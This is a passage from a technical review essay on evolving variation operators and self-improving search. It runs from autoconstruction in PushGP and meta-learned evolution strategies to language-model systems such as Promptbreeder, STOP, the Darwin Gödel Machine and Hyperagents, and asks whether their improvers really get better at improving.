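Age-mediated selection raises a different problem because it doesn't depend on autoconstruction. Spector and Moscovici compare it to age-layered populations and to a method that treats youth as a second objective beside fitness, and both can be used with fixed operators. Isolating what the evolving operators contributed would require giving ordinary PushGP the same age rule. Helmuth and colleagues did not do this, and their fixed operator was strong enough without it.

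Ordinary GP has now solved String Differences too, which weakens the better argument for autoconstruction. Matching hand-written operators would matter less if autoconstruction could also solve a problem they can't. Sobania and colleagues found one study among the 54 that solved String Differences, and it used PushGP with UMAD. Both approaches have now produced a few solutions, with no known success rate for autoconstruction.

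Helmuth and colleagues left four exercises out of their 2018 experiments because, they said, nobody had ever solved them. One of the four was String Differences, although Spector, a coauthor, had reported solving it with and without autoconstruction the year before. Those programs may have failed on unseen test cases, or Helmuth and colleagues may have counted only published results. Either way, it would be unwise to rely heavily on the three solutions.

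### Why continue, and who has

Spector's case for autoconstruction has always rested on its potential rather than its results so far. In 2017, he and Moscovici described it as like genetic programming, "but harder and less successful! But with greater potential?" Spector still hoped that evolving the mechanisms of variation, as nature did, would let the search take on increasingly hard problems. He planned to try more unsolved problems, study how autoconstruction works, and consider what it implies for biology.

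I find this a reasonable motive for research but a weak prediction. Natural evolution had far more time and far larger populations, and it didn't have to compete with a good hand-written alternative. Spector (2016) called it an open question whether autoconstruction could produce more powerful systems than other approaches. The 2017 results leave the question open, and the 2018 results considerably raise the standard to beat. Spector's summary in 2019 was modest: "Evolving evolution is fun; may someday be useful."

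There has been little work since. Spector and Moscovici published their results, which they called preliminary, in a three-page extended abstract for an invited talk. Spector's *Publications* web page, which runs to 2025, lists no later title about autoconstruction among his books, chapters, journal articles and conference papers, and so no full paper on the entropy runs. The later titles are mostly about lexicase selection, modularity, and GP systems that build code in ordinary programming languages. The closest to autoconstruction is a 2024 chapter on "self-programming" Boolean networks.

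Looking only at titles can miss work, and other groups may have continued without Spector. If they did, their work had little influence on program synthesis by 2021. The main approaches that Sobania and colleagues identified were stack-based GP such as PushGP, grammar-guided GP, and GP on linear sequences of register instructions. They called UMAD the "quasi-standard" mutation operator in PushGP, so autoconstruction's most visible legacy is an operator used in a system whose operators don't evolve.

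Spector continued to explore adapting variation to the problem, in a more limited form. In *Effective Adaptive Mutation Rates for Program Synthesis*, Ni and Spector (2024) still considered UMAD the best operator for PushGP but doubted that one mutation rate could suit every problem or every stage of a run. They suspected that a problem that depends on one clever idea needs a high rate, to try many ideas quickly, while a problem with many small details to get right needs a low one. Someone who only wants a working program won't do dozens of runs to find the right rate, so the system has to find it during the run.

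Since mutation rates that evolve with the programs tend to shrink toward zero, they wrote a controller that treats choosing a range of rates as a multi-armed bandit problem. It scores each range by the largest improvement from parent to child among the range's recent uses, much as in Kumar and colleagues' group scoring. After five generations, the controller picks a range at random only 1% of the time and otherwise stays near the best one.

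Ni and Spector report that this method works on software synthesis and on fitting formulas to data. It learns one number for a hand-written operator, starting afresh in each run.

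## What is gained by evolving operators over many complete runs?

Ni and Spector's controller starts from nothing in every run. One could instead look for a good operator beforehand, over many complete runs, and then use it unchanged on new problems. This takes one search nested inside another:

1. An outer search proposes a set of candidate operators.
2. It gives each candidate several complete inner runs on training problems, each from a fresh random population. The operator stays the same throughout a run.
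3. It scores each candidate by the best solutions its runs ended with, averaged over the runs.
4. It selects the higher-scoring candidates, alters them with a hand-written operator, and returns to step 2.

### Why copying doesn't pay here

On Edmonds' original score, an operator that copied its parents got 1 and could rank above crossover. In a nested search, which scores an operator by the result of a complete run, it ranks near the bottom, because a run that only copies ends with the best program from its random initial population. An operator is not penalized for ruining 30% of its children if the run ends well. The operator is also separate from the programs it alters, so it has no lineage within the run for a copier to outgrow.

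Clune and colleagues' test of fixed mutation rates was in effect a small nested search done by hand, and the rate it found did far better than evolving rates. But this rate took the lead only around generation 230, so inner runs of 200 generations would have picked a different one. Shortening the inner runs to save computation therefore brings back some of the bias toward quick results.

### The bill

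Suppose the outer search keeps a population of 100 operators for 50 generations, gives each operator 30 inner runs per generation, and allows 10,000 program evaluations per run. It would then need 150,000 runs and 1.5 billion evaluations.

Evolving operators this way is a poor use of computation for someone with only one problem to solve. The same computation would allow 150,000 ordinary runs on that problem. Even if each run had only a 1 in 50,000 chance of success, there would be a 95% chance that at least one succeeded.

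The operator therefore has to be reused enough to save as many evaluations as were used to evolve it. If it halves the evaluations that a run needs, this takes 300,000 runs, and if it saves a tenth, 1.5 million. An operator in a popular software package could reach such numbers across all its users. One that suits a single laboratory's problem probably won't, so it is probably worth evolving only if it solves something that no other operator can.

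Thirty runs give only a rough estimate of how good an operator is. If 100 operators all solve the training problem half the time, the luckiest will typically solve it in about 22 of its 30 runs and look much better than it is. Fresh runs on the same problem correct for this luck, but only a test on other problems can show whether the operator is worth reusing.

### Evolved algorithms with hand-written parts

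In *Evolving Evolutionary Algorithms Using Linear Genetic Programming*, Oltean (2005) evolved the procedure that an evolutionary algorithm runs once per generation. Each candidate procedure is a list of 80 instructions that act on an array of 40 solutions. For example, one instruction might copy the better of solutions 3 and 6 into position 7, and the next might replace solution 2 with a cross between solutions 0 and 2.

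The crossover and mutation operators that these instructions call are hand-written. For numerical problems, crossover averages the two parents and mutation adds small random numbers. The outer search therefore determines only which operations happen, in what order and to which solutions. This gives it more control than setting a rate would, but Edmonds went further and evolved the form of the operators themselves.

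Oltean trained each algorithm on one problem and tested it on others. For numerical optimization, he trained on one function of five variables and used ten functions for the test, nine of them new. The evolved algorithm beat a standard genetic algorithm on all ten. However, it created 56 new solutions per generation and the standard algorithm only 20. When Oltean gave the standard algorithm a population of 56, the evolved one did better on three functions, equally well on two and worse on five. Three of the differences were statistically significant, and all three favored the standard algorithm. (He describes the significance tests as belonging to the first comparison, but the values fit only the second.)

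The results were better on the traveling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities. Oltean evolved an algorithm using one map of 48 cities, and it then found shorter tours than the standard algorithm on all 26 new maps, by 0.4% to 5.8%. It also found better solutions on every new instance of the quadratic assignment problem, which asks for the lowest-cost way to assign facilities to locations. This time, the two algorithms made the same number of evaluations.

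These wins on unseen problems are consistent, but the standard algorithm used for comparison was weak. Oltean notes that his standard algorithm did very poorly on the traveling salesman problem compared with published algorithms, because it didn't preserve the best solution from one generation to the next. An evolved list of instructions can keep a good solution by never overwriting its position, and this alone might explain the wins.

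### A control that the evolved algorithms may have failed

Dioşan and Oltean (2009), in *Evolutionary Design of Evolutionary Algorithms*, used a simpler representation in which each candidate has 50 steps. Each step makes a child by crossover, mutation or both in turn, then adds it to the population or uses it to replace the worst member or its parent if the child is better. They evolved ten algorithms, each on a different function of ten variables, and tried many combinations of crossover and mutation rates for every candidate. They put the time at several days per training function. They saw the method as a way to find a good design once, on small cases, and advised against using it as a problem solver.

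When solutions were lists of real numbers, the evolved algorithms had better averages on nine of the ten training functions than a steady-state genetic algorithm, which replaces one poor solution at a time. Dioşan and Oltean call nine of the differences significant, but only three of the p-values they report are below 0.05. Replacing the worst member was the main rule in eight of the ten evolved algorithms. The outer search had therefore largely reproduced the steady-state design, so small differences are not surprising.

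When solutions were written as bit strings, the evolved algorithms won on all ten functions, and by larger margins. They also scaled better to 30 variables, still winning on all ten functions, whereas the evolved algorithms for real numbers lost on eight.

Dioşan and Oltean also ran every evolved algorithm on the other nine functions. None failed badly, but no evolved algorithm beat the standard ones on every function. With real numbers, one of the algorithms that transferred well beat the steady-state algorithm on six of the ten functions.

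They then tested whether the evolved order of operations mattered by shuffling it 50 times while keeping the number of operations of each type the same. The shuffled algorithms had the better average in 10 of 20 cases, even compared with what the evolved ones achieved in 100 generations, twice the length of a training run. These figures don't support their claim that none of the shuffled algorithms could compete with the evolved ones. The evolved mix of operations may still have been useful, but its order, which accounts for much of the enormous search space, seems to have contributed little.

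*On the Evolution of Evolutionary Algorithms* (Tavares, Machado and colleagues, 2004) formally describes how a nested search could evolve several components of an evolutionary algorithm, including its variation operators. But its experiments evolved only the mapping from genomes to solutions, so they did not test whether an evolved operator works on new problems.

### An update rule that transferred

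Lange, Schaul and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Evolution Strategies via Meta-Black-Box Optimization*, obtained much stronger results with the same nested arrangement. They worked with evolution strategies that search around a single point. The strategy draws N candidates at random around a mean m, evaluates them, and moves the mean toward the good ones:

m′ = (1 − α)m + α(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_N x_N)

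Here x₁ to x_N are the candidates, w₁ to w_N are their weights, and α is a learning rate. A similar formula adjusts how widely the next candidates spread in each dimension. A common hand-written rule gives equal weights to the best few candidates and zero to the rest, and keeps α fixed.

Lange and colleagues used a neural network with fewer than 500 parameters to set the weights and learning rates. To set the weights, the network takes in how far each candidate's fitness is from the average, the candidate's rank, and whether it beats the best score so far. It combines these by attention, a calculation in which a candidate's weight doesn't depend on its place in the order. The same part of the network sets the learning rate for every dimension. The network can therefore work with any number of candidates and dimensions, whereas Oltean's instructions referred to fixed positions in an array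 of 40.

The outer search used CMA-ES, an existing evolution strategy, to optimize the network's parameters. The training problems were standard test functions of two to ten variables, with added noise and randomly shifted optima. The table gives approximate figures for the computation used here and in the earlier examples.

| Search | Candidates tested | Inner runs per candidate | Evaluations per run | Total evaluations |
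|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 5,000 | 30 | 10,000 | 1.5 billion |
| Oltean, traveling salesman | 25,000 | 25 | 5,500 | 3.4 billion |
| Dioşan and Oltean, one function | 10,000 | 3,000 | 2,500 | 75 billion |
| Lange and colleagues | 384,000 | 128 | 800 | 39 billion |

The 39 billion evaluations take less time than their number suggests, because a function of ten variables is quick to compute and the computer can do many runs in parallel. The user's problems may take far longer to evaluate, as when each evaluation simulates a robot. An operator trained on fast problems can then save as much time as its training took after far fewer uses than a count of evaluations would suggest.

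Evolving an operator over many complete runs only helps if the operator transfers to new problems. Lange and colleagues trained their learned strategy on problems with at most ten dimensions, and it transferred to training small image classifiers and simulated robot controllers with thousands of parameters. With the smallest budget it beat the established strategies on five of seven tasks, and with larger budgets it was still the best on most tasks. The comparison seems reasonably fair, since they also tuned the other strategies' settings.

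The variety of the training problems probably explains much of the difference from Oltean's results. When Lange and colleagues trained the strategy on a single two-dimensional function, it did worse on robot control than when they trained it on five functions, and training on ten worked better still. The larger sets also included more dimensions, so we can't attribute the improvement to the number of functions alone. However, the strategy adjusts each dimension separately, which makes it less effective when variables interact, and the part that sets the learning rates could work poorly in runs much longer than those in training.

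They also worked out what the network had learned. Fixing the learning rates did little harm, and a short formula reproduced the weights well:

wⱼ = softmax(20 × [1 − sigmoid(12.5 × (rank(j)/N − 0.5))])

The sigmoid function turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and softmax turns the results into positive weights that add up to 1. The best candidates get nearly equal weights. A candidate a quarter of the way down the ranking gets about 45% of the top weight, and one 40% of the way down gets about 1% of it. So the formula is a softened version of the old rule of averaging the best few. On the robot tasks, the formula performed about as well as the network.

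This is a good outcome for a nested search. The 39 billion evaluations produced one line of mathematics that a person could have written but hadn't, and anyone can now use it without repeating the search or running the network.

*Discovering Attention-Based Genetic Algorithms via Meta-Black-Box Optimization* (2023) extended the approach to genetic algorithms. According to *The Agentic Scientist* (2026), these algorithms also generalize across classes of problems.

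### No free lunch

In one sense, no outer search can find an operator that is best for every problem, however long it runs. This follows from the no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in the 1990s. The theorems concern black-box algorithms, which use no information about a problem except the scores of the candidates they have tried. As Dioşan and Oltean summarize them, no such algorithm does better than any other when results are averaged over every possible problem.

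A tiny case shows why. Suppose there are three candidate programs, and each either works or doesn't, which gives eight possible problems. Whichever program a search tries first, it works in four of the eight. In the other four, whichever program the search tries next works in two. Every order of trying them therefore does equally well on average, and the first result gives no help in choosing the second candidate. (The calculation assumes that the search never tries the same program twice.)

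If an operator evolved by nested search beats random search on its training problems, it must do worse than random search on average over all other problems, because the two perform equally well on average over all problems.

But "all the others" includes every possible assignment of scores to programs, weighted equally, and almost all of these assignments have no pattern. Without a pattern, a parent's fitness doesn't help predict its children's fitness, so selection is useless with any operator. Real GP problems do have patterns. For example, `(AND a b)` and `(AND b a)` always get the same score because they compute the same thing, whereas in the theorem's average their scores are unrelated.

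The theorems therefore allow one operator to be better than another on every problem that people want to solve. UMAD's advantage over the standard PushGP operators, for example, is compatible with the theorems. Only experiments can show how widely an operator works across the problems people care about.

Dioşan and Oltean correctly note that their mixed results don't contradict the theorems, but the theorems don't explain the results either. Their ten functions are all highly structured, and the theorems allow one algorithm to perform best on all ten. A likelier explanation is that they trained each algorithm on a single function.

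### Using the operator while improving it

Lange and colleagues' results are good evidence that search can find better update rules than the usual hand-written ones. But they aren't evidence that a run can improve its own operators as it goes along, because the outer search used the final results of complete runs. A run in progress can't choose its operators this way, since its final result doesn't exist yet.

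A nested search also has more data for judging each operator. Lange and colleagues tested every candidate on 128 complete runs, whereas an operator in Edmonds' population had about three children per generation. A bad candidate in a nested search spoils only its own inner runs, since the next run starts from a fresh population, while a bad operator within a single run damages the population that every later operator has to work with.

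In an experiment that comes closer to self-improvement, Lange and colleagues started with a random network and used it as the update rule of the outer search for better networks. Whenever a candidate beat the best score, it became the outer search's new update rule. This worked, and the final strategy transferred to the robot tasks. When they instead used an already trained network as the outer rule and kept it fixed, training scores rose fastest, but the resulting strategy did not transfer well. They speculate that the self-improving version transferred better because each network had to do well on the training problems and drive further improvement.

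In the outer search, then, the rule did improve during the run that used it, but the conditions were unusually favorable. The outer search was itself looking for a good update rule, so a candidate's score was also a fairly direct measure of its value to the outer search. In a GP run on parity, a program's score does not measure how well its child-building code works. Every score in Lange and colleagues' experiment still came from complete inner runs, and a hand-written rule decided when to replace the network. Strategies found with the fixed CMA-ES transferred as well, so improving the outer rule had no obvious advantage over using a good rule that never changed.

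*Task-free Adaptive Meta Black-box Optimization* (2026) proposes a method that needs no training tasks, because earlier methods depend on tasks that people have to design. The method represents the evolutionary operators as functions with adjustable parameters and learns these parameters during the search, using only the data that the search generates. Showing that this learning helps would require a comparison with the same operators under well-chosen fixed parameters, using the same number of evaluations.

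## Do language-model systems that rewrite their own improvement procedure gain from it?

Operators that change programs at random, whether written by people or evolved, produce many broken or useless children. A large language model, which learns from huge amounts of text and code, makes better changes. Given a program and an instruction to improve it, the model usually returns a program that runs. Since 2023, several groups have built systems in which the model also rewrites the instructions or code that direct these changes.

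A system that uses a fixed language model only to mutate programs does not rewrite its own improvement procedure. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) makes the same distinction. In all the systems discussed here, the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) stay fixed, and only the text or code around the model changes.

A system that rewrites its own improvement procedure may find better solutions, as any search can. Its improver, the part that proposes changes, may also get better at proposing them, and this advantage may or may not carry over to new tasks. A rising score alone isn't enough to tell these gains apart. The most useful comparison is a frozen-improver control, which repeats the search with the original improver making every change. If everything else is equal, any difference in results is due to changing the improver.

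### Evolving the instructions for mutation

Fernando, Banarse and colleagues (2023), in *Promptbreeder*, evolved prompts, the instructions that a model receives along with a question. Each of the 50 members of the population has two task-prompts, which the model applies in turn to answer a question, and a mutation-prompt, which tells the model how to alter the task-prompts. One pass through the loop goes like this:

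1. The system draws two members at random and compares their fitness, which is their accuracy on 100 random training questions.
2. It replaces the loser with a copy of the winner.
3. It alters the copy with one of nine operators, chosen at random. In the standard one, the model receives the mutation-prompt followed by a task-prompt, and its output becomes the new task-prompt.

Two of the operators also change the mutation-prompt. For example, the model may receive the fixed instruction "Please summarize and improve the following instruction:" followed by the old mutation-prompt. The model writes a new mutation-prompt, and the system immediately applies it to the task-prompt. Mutation-prompts have no score of their own, so they spread by second-order selection, along with the task-prompts they accompany. The nine operators, the tournament and the fitness measure stay fixed.

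Copying was a problem here too. When Fernando and colleagues showed the model a list of prompts with their fitness values, it tended to copy entries from the list. They stopped showing it the values and removed near-duplicates.

A run took between 1,000 and 2,000 fitness evaluations, or 100,000 to 200,000 answered questions. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, the best evolved prompt scored 83.9%. OPRO, which uses one fixed mutation-prompt, had scored 80.2%, though it also differs in other ways. On hate-speech detection, evolved prompts scored 89%, compared with 80% for a simple hand-written one. Fernando and colleagues give one score per dataset, so it is hard to tell how much the results vary between runs. Some evolved prompts were strange, such as the winning GSM8K prompt, which was just the word "SOLUTION" and a stray quotation mark.

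There is less evidence that the mutation-prompts improved. The most successful one in a GSM8K run produced a better task-prompt 24% of the time, but apart from a British spelling, it was identical to the fixed, human-written instruction for rewriting mutation-prompts.

The most successful operator produced a better child 42% of the time. It discards the old mutation-prompt and writes a new one from the problem description and a random piece of general advice. Revising the inherited mutation-prompt worked 23% of the time, and direct mutation 12%. New mutation-prompts apparently helped, but writing them from scratch worked better than revising inherited ones. Chance also affects these rates. If parent and child answer different batches of 100 questions, and both have a true accuracy of 80%, the child will score higher about 46% of the time.

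For the frozen-improver control, Fernando and colleagues used smaller runs with ten members and 200 evaluations. Fitness was lower in most cases when the mutation-prompts could not evolve, but varying the initial task-prompts mattered more. They give figures for a hate-speech test with a deliberately vague problem description:

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Complete system | 81.6% |
| No varied starting prompts of either kind, mutation-prompts frozen | 68.7% |
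| The same, but mutation-prompts evolve | 70.4% |
| The same, with varied starting mutation-prompts as well | 73.7% |

Evolving the mutation-prompts accounts for 1.7 of the 12.9 points between the complete system and the most restricted version. It might have contributed more if the parts had been restored in a different order. But 1.7 points is small for runs of this size, and chance could explain it.

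### An improver applied to itself

In *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023) made the improver a program that could work on its own code. An improver I takes a solution s, a utility function u that scores solutions, and a language model L, and returns a new solution. They wrote a simple seed improver, I₀, which prompts the model for several improved versions of s and returns the highest-scoring one.

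They scored an improver by the solutions it produced. Its meta-utility, û, is the average score of the solutions it returns on a set of tasks. Each round produces a new improver:

Iₜ = Iₜ₋₁(û, Iₜ₋₁, L)

In the first round, the seed improver receives its own code to improve. It prompts GPT-4 for new versions and tests each one by using it to improve a weak program for the task. The version that produces the best programs becomes I₁, which then works on its own code in the same way. The language model, the utility function and the limits on computation stay fixed. There is only one improver at a time, with no population to fall back on if a change goes wrong.

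The main task was a harder problem related to Edmonds' parity problem. The program has to output the parity of certain bits among ten inputs, and it must infer which bits count from examples, some of which are mislabeled. The seed improver scored about 61%. Over five runs with GPT-4, the average score on new instances rose during the first three rounds. A fixed improver that kept making suggestions and building on the best one until its budget ran out scored 64.2%.

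Zelikman and colleagues then took one of the better improvers, after four rounds, and tried it on five other tasks without further changes.

| Task | Starting solution | Seed improver | Later improver |
|---|---|---|---|
| String grid distance | 43.9% | 44.3% | 56.7% |
| Modified quadratic assignment | 20.4% | 20.6% | 22.1% |
| Satisfying logical formulas (3SAT) | 0% | 21.2% | 75.1% |
| Dividing a network (Maxcut) | 0% | 58.7% | 74.2% |
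| Parity without noise | 50.0% | 59.3% | 81.7% |

The later improver did better than the seed improver on every task, although it had not been used on any of them before, so GPT-4 had written an improver that was useful beyond the original task. Some of the gain may come from searching longer, since the seed improver makes only one round of suggestions.

These comparisons leave open whether applying the improver to itself was useful. A frozen-improver control would have the seed improver do all the rewriting:

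Iₜ = I₀(û, Iₜ₋₁, L)

If this produced equally good improvers, rewriting the code would still have been worthwhile, but using the rewritten code for the next rewrite would have added nothing. Zelikman and colleagues point out that being better at the tasks does not necessarily make an improver better at improving itself.

With weaker models, the improvers got worse. Only 3 of 25 runs with GPT-3.5 (12%) produced an improvement of at least 3%, and the average score fell. Some of its improvers changed random strings in a few lines of code, which did little damage to short task programs but ruined the longer improver. When most of the proposed changes were harmful, the system sometimes selected an improver that returned its input unchanged, and improvement stopped. Such an improver is like a variation operator that only copies its parent, although this system has no population and no lineages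 competing for places. Another model, Mixtral, mostly made small, harmless changes, such as better documentation, and its scores declined more slowly.

GPT-4 also made some bad proposals. It often added a genetic algorithm to the improver, and many of these changed random characters, which had almost no chance of working. The more sensible versions used the language model for mutation and crossover. An early scoring function also gave very high scores to some programs that had not done the task.

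These results are from 2023 and used models that are now old, so the failures are weak evidence of what current models would do. Zelikman and colleagues did not think their system's improvers were better than ones that experts could write. Later work moved from short programs and puzzles to agents, programs that let a model use tools over many steps.

### An archive of agents that edit their own code

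*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) presents a system whose agents solve programming tasks and also edit their own code. In *Goedel Machines*, Schmidhuber argues that the rewrites his proof-based machine accepts are globally optimal, within the limits of what can be proved. The Darwin Gödel Machine lacks this guarantee and tests its changes on benchmarks instead.

Jeff Clune, one of the senior authors, had earlier led the Avida study of mutation rates. The new system archives every agent that can still edit code, so a successful lineage can't push the others out, as it could in the Avida populations.

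The archive starts with one simple agent, which has a tool for running commands and another for viewing and overwriting whole files. One pass through the loop goes like this:

1. The system selects a parent from the archive, favoring agents with high scores and few working children.
2. A separate model reads the parent's log from a failed task and suggests one improvement, such as a tool that edits part of a file.
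3. The parent makes this change to a copy of its own code.
4. The system tests the new agent on ten tasks. If it can still edit code, it goes on to further tests and enters the archive.

The child can use its new editing tool both on benchmark tasks and when it next modifies its own code, so a gain on the benchmark may also mean it has become better at modifying itself.

The selection rule gives an agent with score α and n working children the weight

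w = 1/(1 + exp(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n)

An agent that solves 50% of its tasks and has four working children gets a weight of 0.10. One that solves 30% and has no children gets 0.12, so the weaker agent is slightly more likely to become a parent. This rule, the benchmark tasks and the models are fixed. Because the procedure for suggesting improvements is also fixed, the agents control how to make a change but not how the system chooses which change to make.

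### What the frozen improver could do

Zhang and colleagues ran the system for 80 iterations on SWE-bench, a set of problems from real software projects, and Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages. In the frozen-improver control, the original agent modified every parent. Another version had no archive and always modified the latest working agent, and a third always chose the best agent as the parent.

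| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot | New agents able to edit code (SWE-bench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% | |
| Complete system | 50.0% | 38.0% | 51.3% |
| Frozen improver | 39.0% | 28.0% | 32.5% |
| No archive | 23.0% | 14.0% | 32.5% |
| Best agent always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% | |

With the improver frozen, the system gained 19 points on SWE-bench and 14 on Polyglot. Letting the improver change added 11 points on SWE-bench and 10 on Polyglot, for total gains of 30 and 24. More than half of the improvement on each benchmark therefore didn't require a better improver.

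The archive was more important, since removing it lowered scores by 27 and 24 points. Without it, the latest agent had to make the next change even if the last change had damaged it, and the Polyglot score ended where it had started. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored below their own parents, so a worse program could lead to a better one, as in Clune's earlier experiments with fitness valleys.

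The extra 10 points on Polyglot are probably not just luck. Three runs of the complete system averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. If the control varies similarly, its 28.0% is well outside the usual range. But Zhang and colleagues report only one score for the control on each benchmark, and the SWE-bench comparison is between single runs.

The complete system also cost more to run than the control. One run on SWE-bench cost about $22,000 and took two weeks, while a run of the control cost about $10,000. For the price of one complete run, someone could run the control twice and keep the better result, or run it once for longer. Extra time might not help much, because the control's gains tapered off early, but a comparison at equal cost would settle this.

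The last column of the table gives more direct evidence about the improver. About 41 of the 80 new agents (51.3%) could still edit code after the complete system's changes, compared with 26 after the frozen improver's. This suggests that the later agents were better at modifying code without breaking it. However, the parents differed between the runs, and some programs may be easier to modify safely. The version without an archive also let its agents modify themselves but did no better than the frozen improver on this measure.

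The Polyglot scores in the table come from 50 tasks. When Zhang and colleagues tested the agents on the whole benchmark, the starting agent scored 14.2% and the best agent 30.7%, a smaller gain than the table shows. Choosing the best of many agents on a small test tends to favor those that scored well by luck.

### Better agents on new tasks

The best agent from SWE-bench scored 28.9% on the full Polyglot benchmark, about twice the starting agent's 14.2%. Transfer in the other direction was weaker, with the agent from Polyglot scoring 24.5% on SWE-bench, compared with the starting agent's 20.0%. The SWE-bench agent also worked with other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet instead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it scored 59.5% and the starting agent scored 19.0%.

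The Polyglot agent's improvements carried over much less well to other models. It had evolved with o3-mini answering the benchmark tasks. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet it scored 33.3%, compared with 32.0% for the starting agent, and with Claude 3.7 Sonnet the difference was 1.2 points. Much of what evolution found for Polyglot may have compensated for weaknesses specific to o3-mini.

The agent's task here is to solve programming problems, so these tests measure whether a better solution carries over, not whether the agent's ability to improve other agents does. To test that ability, one would have the starting agent and the best agent each modify the same unfamiliar agents, with the same budget, and compare the results.

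### Judging an agent by its descendants

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, an agent's chance of becoming a parent depends mainly on its own score. But an agent can solve tasks well and still be bad at producing better agents. The Huxley-Gödel Machine (2025) instead selects an agent by the results of its clade, which is the agent and all its descendants. Schmidhuber is one of the paper's authors, according to the reference list of *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026).

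*Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes how the system combines the results of an agent's clade (the agent and all its descendants) into a measure called clade-level metaproductivity, then uses Thompson sampling to choose which agent to expand. For each agent, the system draws a random success rate from the range that the clade's results make plausible, and it selects the agent with the highest draw. That agent produces a modified version of itself, whose test results count toward the clades of all its ancestors. A clade with few results has a wide range of plausible rates, so its agent still has some chance of being selected.

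Suppose that agents A and B each have three children, and that every agent has attempted 60 tasks.

| | Tasks solved by the agent | Tasks solved by its children | Clade's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 20, 22, 18 | 37.5% |
| B | 24 | 30, 33, 33 | 50% |

The Darwin Gödel Machine's rule would choose A nearly twice as often as B because A's own score is higher. Thompson sampling on these clade results would choose B more than 99% of the time. This makes second-order selection much more direct, since B's success at producing better agents counts in its favor as soon as the system has tested those agents.

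A simple average over a clade still doesn't distinguish agents that produce better descendants from agents that perform well themselves. An agent that solved 30 of its 60 tasks and produced only exact copies of itself would have the same 50% clade success rate as B. Subtracting the ancestor's score would separate the two, but it would also favor poor agents, which are easier to improve.

The Huxley-Gödel Machine is based on a theorem that, under certain assumptions, knowing every agent's true metaproductivity would be enough to simulate a Gödel machine. In practice, the system has to estimate metaproductivity from the descendants produced so far, so an agent whose best descendants would appear ten generations later could look unpromising for a long time.

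Related systems differ in when and how they make changes. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while working on a software problem, so it needs no separate series of generations. The *Mendel Gödel Machine* (August 2026) adds what its title calls comparative evolution of coding agents.

### Making the editing procedure editable

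The Darwin Gödel Machine depends on its benchmark requiring the same skills as self-improvement. This is reasonable for programming, but an agent that got better at writing poetry would not necessarily get better at editing its own code. The system's procedure for suggesting changes was also hand-written.

*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) addressed both problems by putting a task agent and a meta agent in one editable program. The task agent does the work that the system scores, and the meta agent modifies the program, including its own code. In the first hyperagent, the task agent calls a language model once, and the meta agent can run commands and edit files.

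In each pass, the system selects a hyperagent from an archive and runs its meta agent. The meta agent can see the program's code, earlier test results and the number of iterations left, and it may change any part of the program. The system then tests the new task agent and adds the new hyperagent to the archive. For example, one meta agent might add code that records which changes raised the score, and its descendants could consult this record before making their own changes. Zhang and colleagues report that the evolved programs acquired persistent memory and ways to track performance.

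In the main experiments, the language models, the tests and the rule for selecting parents stayed fixed. The improver varies itself, as in the loop Schmidhuber wanted in 1987, but it cannot change the rule used to judge the results.

On Polyglot, the hyperagents improved about as much as the Darwin Gödel Machine, even though nobody designed them specifically for programming. They also improved at reviewing papers and at designing rewards for training robots, and these gains carried over to test tasks not used during the search. Earlier self-improving methods struggled with both kinds of task unless people customized them.

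When Zhang and colleagues froze the improver, their system made little or no progress. Freezing had a smaller effect in the Darwin Gödel Machine, which still achieved more than half of its gains with a frozen improver. One likely reason is that Zhang and colleagues deliberately made their first meta agent very simple. Freezing that agent is a fair control for whether this system benefits from changing its improver, but the frozen agent is a weak stand-in for the best improver people could write. PushGP's standard operators were a weak stand-in in the same way in the comparison with AutoDoG. A stronger control would give a fixed meta agent memory and performance tracking from the start.

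The transfer experiment is more informative. Zhang and colleagues took hyperagents that had evolved on paper review and robotics and used them to produce agents for a new task, grading solutions to Olympiad-level math problems. The hyperagents still produced better agents. When the researchers separated the meta agent from the task agent, they found that nearly all of the benefit came from the meta agent.

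This is the best evidence from any of these systems that an improver became better at improving. The Darwin Gödel Machine's transfer tests could not show this, because they measured only how well the agents solved tasks. The improver also helped with kinds of problem on which it had not evolved, though it was tested in too few domains to establish how far the benefit extends.

### Testing for compounding gains

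An improver can get better without making later improvement any faster. Suppose we measure an improver by how many points it adds, on a fixed budget, to the scores of a standard set of agents. The original improver, I₀, adds 4 points, and it produces a new improver, I₁, which adds 6. I₁ is better by this measure, but to tell whether it also speeds up later improvement, we need to compare how much I₀ and I₁ each improve I₁.

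| Who modifies I₁ | Points added by the result, if gains compound | If they don't |
|---|---|---|
| I₀ | 7 | 7 |
| I₁ | 9 | 7 |

In both columns, the improver has gone from 4 points to at least 7. Only in the middle column did the better improver produce a larger further gain than the old one would have. Even that is only one step, and the advantage could disappear in the next round. Improvement accelerates only if the gain per dollar also keeps rising over several rounds.

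A test that needs less compute would freeze the improver at different points in a run. One could run the Darwin Gödel Machine normally for 40 iterations, then let the best improver so far make all the changes for the next 40. If this did as well as a run with no freezing, the later changes to the improver contributed nothing. The existing control froze the improver at the start, so it can't distinguish one useful early change from a long series of them. One could also compare the share of new agents that can still edit code in the first and second halves of a run.

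Benchmark scores are a poor measure of acceleration because they can't exceed 100%, and the tasks still unsolved tend to be the hardest. An improver might get better at a steady or even increasing rate while its score rose ever more slowly. The fixed language model may also limit progress, since better code around it can't make it capable of everything. Testing every improver on the same standard agents would partly avoid this problem.

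Zhang and colleagues report that hyperagents carried improvements from one setting into another, where these compounded with further self-improvement. This could mean that an evolved hyperagent starts ahead and keeps its lead, or that it also improves its own improver faster than a new hyperagent would. Only the second would be acceleration. They write that their results "do not yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement", which they describe as a long-term motivation for the work.
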